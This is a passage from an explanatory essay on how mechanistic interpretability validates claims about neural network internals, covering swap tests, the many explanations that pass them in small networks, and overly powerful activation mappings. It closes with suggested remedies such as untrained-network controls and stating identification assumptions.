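Swaps usually provide evidence of the second kind, showing that changing a component is sufficient to shift the output. They don't show that the component is necessary, or that no other component could have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend checking both whether inserting the activity produces the behaviour and whether disrupting it stops the behaviour. Even finding both would not rule out other pathways.

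Their classification may make networks seem more like patients than they are. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single change, whereas a surgeon can't repeat the same moment with different activity in the brain. Joshi and colleagues answer that the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. Changing one component normally changes the components after it, and letting them change can give a different result from holding them constant.

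Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from fifty papers about the insides of models. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For instance, some researchers wrote of "the" circuit after showing only that changing a circuit had an effect. The count depends on how strong a claim one takes verbs such as "encodes" to make, and Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. But the wording matters, because calling something "the" circuit makes a claim of part identity, which is false if another circuit in the model does the same job.

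### How many explanations can pass?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations that pass such tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They distinguish what algorithm a network uses from where in the network it runs. Some researchers start with "where": they find a circuit that can do the task, then interpret it. Others start with "what": they propose an algorithm, then search for components that match its steps when their activity is swapped.

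One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. Many algorithms can compute even this simple function. For example, a network could test whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if only the first is true. Or it could detect "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" separately, and output 1 if either occurs.

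Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons that passed every swap. Some of these belonged to one algorithm and some to the other. When they started with circuits instead, they found 85 that could do the task perfectly on their own. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 in all. (They tested these by whether the activity in each neuron fitted the proposed logical step, not by swaps.)

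Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 for searches that began with an algorithm and from 38 to 910,000 for those that began with a circuit. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

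These figures partly reflect how easy the tests were. Ignoring some added noise, "exclusive or" has only four inputs and so sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, while the sum of three digits has a million pairs. A hypothesis tested on a million swaps has far more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that could each do those layers' part of the task.

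The explanations also conflict to different degrees. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network may hold copies of a quantity, such as a sum, so two explanations that locate it in different neurons can both be true. They contradict each other only if each claims to give the only location. Explanations that propose different algorithms conflict more seriously, because they give a researcher two answers about how the network works.

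### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search allows researchers only to rotate the coordinates of a layer's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping between activity and algorithm can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, given five assumptions:

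- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a powerful enough mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer keeps all the information about 1, 2 and 3, the mapping can calculate 1 + 2 even if the network never does. After a swap, the mapping can set the layer's activity to whatever pattern makes the rest of the network output 12.

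Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can find such mappings in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order in which the two names appear, then uses it to choose between them. With a complicated mapping, this algorithm scored 100 per cent on untrained language models. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so the theorem does not cover them.

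In a small network trained on a version of the task with matching pairs, the relevant information seemed easier to find in early layers than in the last one when researchers used rotations as the mapping. This difference disappeared when they used more complicated mappings. So a claim about *where* a network computes something can depend on how complicated a mapping researchers allow.

The mappings worked on new sentences only when the names in them had appeared during the search. A mapping that had captured how the model identifies the right person should have worked for any name.

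### Possible remedies

Researchers can restrict the mapping, for example to rotations. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained version of the largest model that Sutter and colleagues examined, and their scores generally improved as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using such simple mappings when there is reason to think that the model represents the relevant information in this way. But a restriction to rotations could miss information represented in other ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* mentions schemes in which a feature corresponds to an angle or a magnitude rather than a direction. Restricting the mapping therefore makes the conclusion depend on an assumption about how networks represent information, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

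Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control. If a hypothesis scores as well there as in the trained network, the score is not evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm. Researchers can use this control without knowing in advance which mappings are too powerful.

Further tests can also eliminate rival explanations. Testing on new names revealed the flaw in Sutter and colleagues' mappings, and the input pair 1, 2, 3 and 5, 0, 4 separates hypotheses that the original pair could not. The best new inputs are those for which the remaining explanations predict different results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal conclusions. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at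 least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Choosing the simplest explanation is less reliable. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account of a network. In their experiments, choosing by simplicity still left more than one explanation.

Another response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also discuss the view that an explanation only has to be useful, and illustrate it with a dispute about whether swaps can create an "interpretability illusion". In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap might activate a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't normally use, and so mislead researchers about how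 the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network.

That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model on familiar inputs. But unlike the two formulations of mechanics, two explanations of a model can make the same predictions for every input tested so far and different predictions for the next one. Suppose two accounts of how a model refuses harmful requests both pass every swap test, but only one implies that the model will also refuse when the request is in code. An engineer deciding whether to release the model can't accept both.
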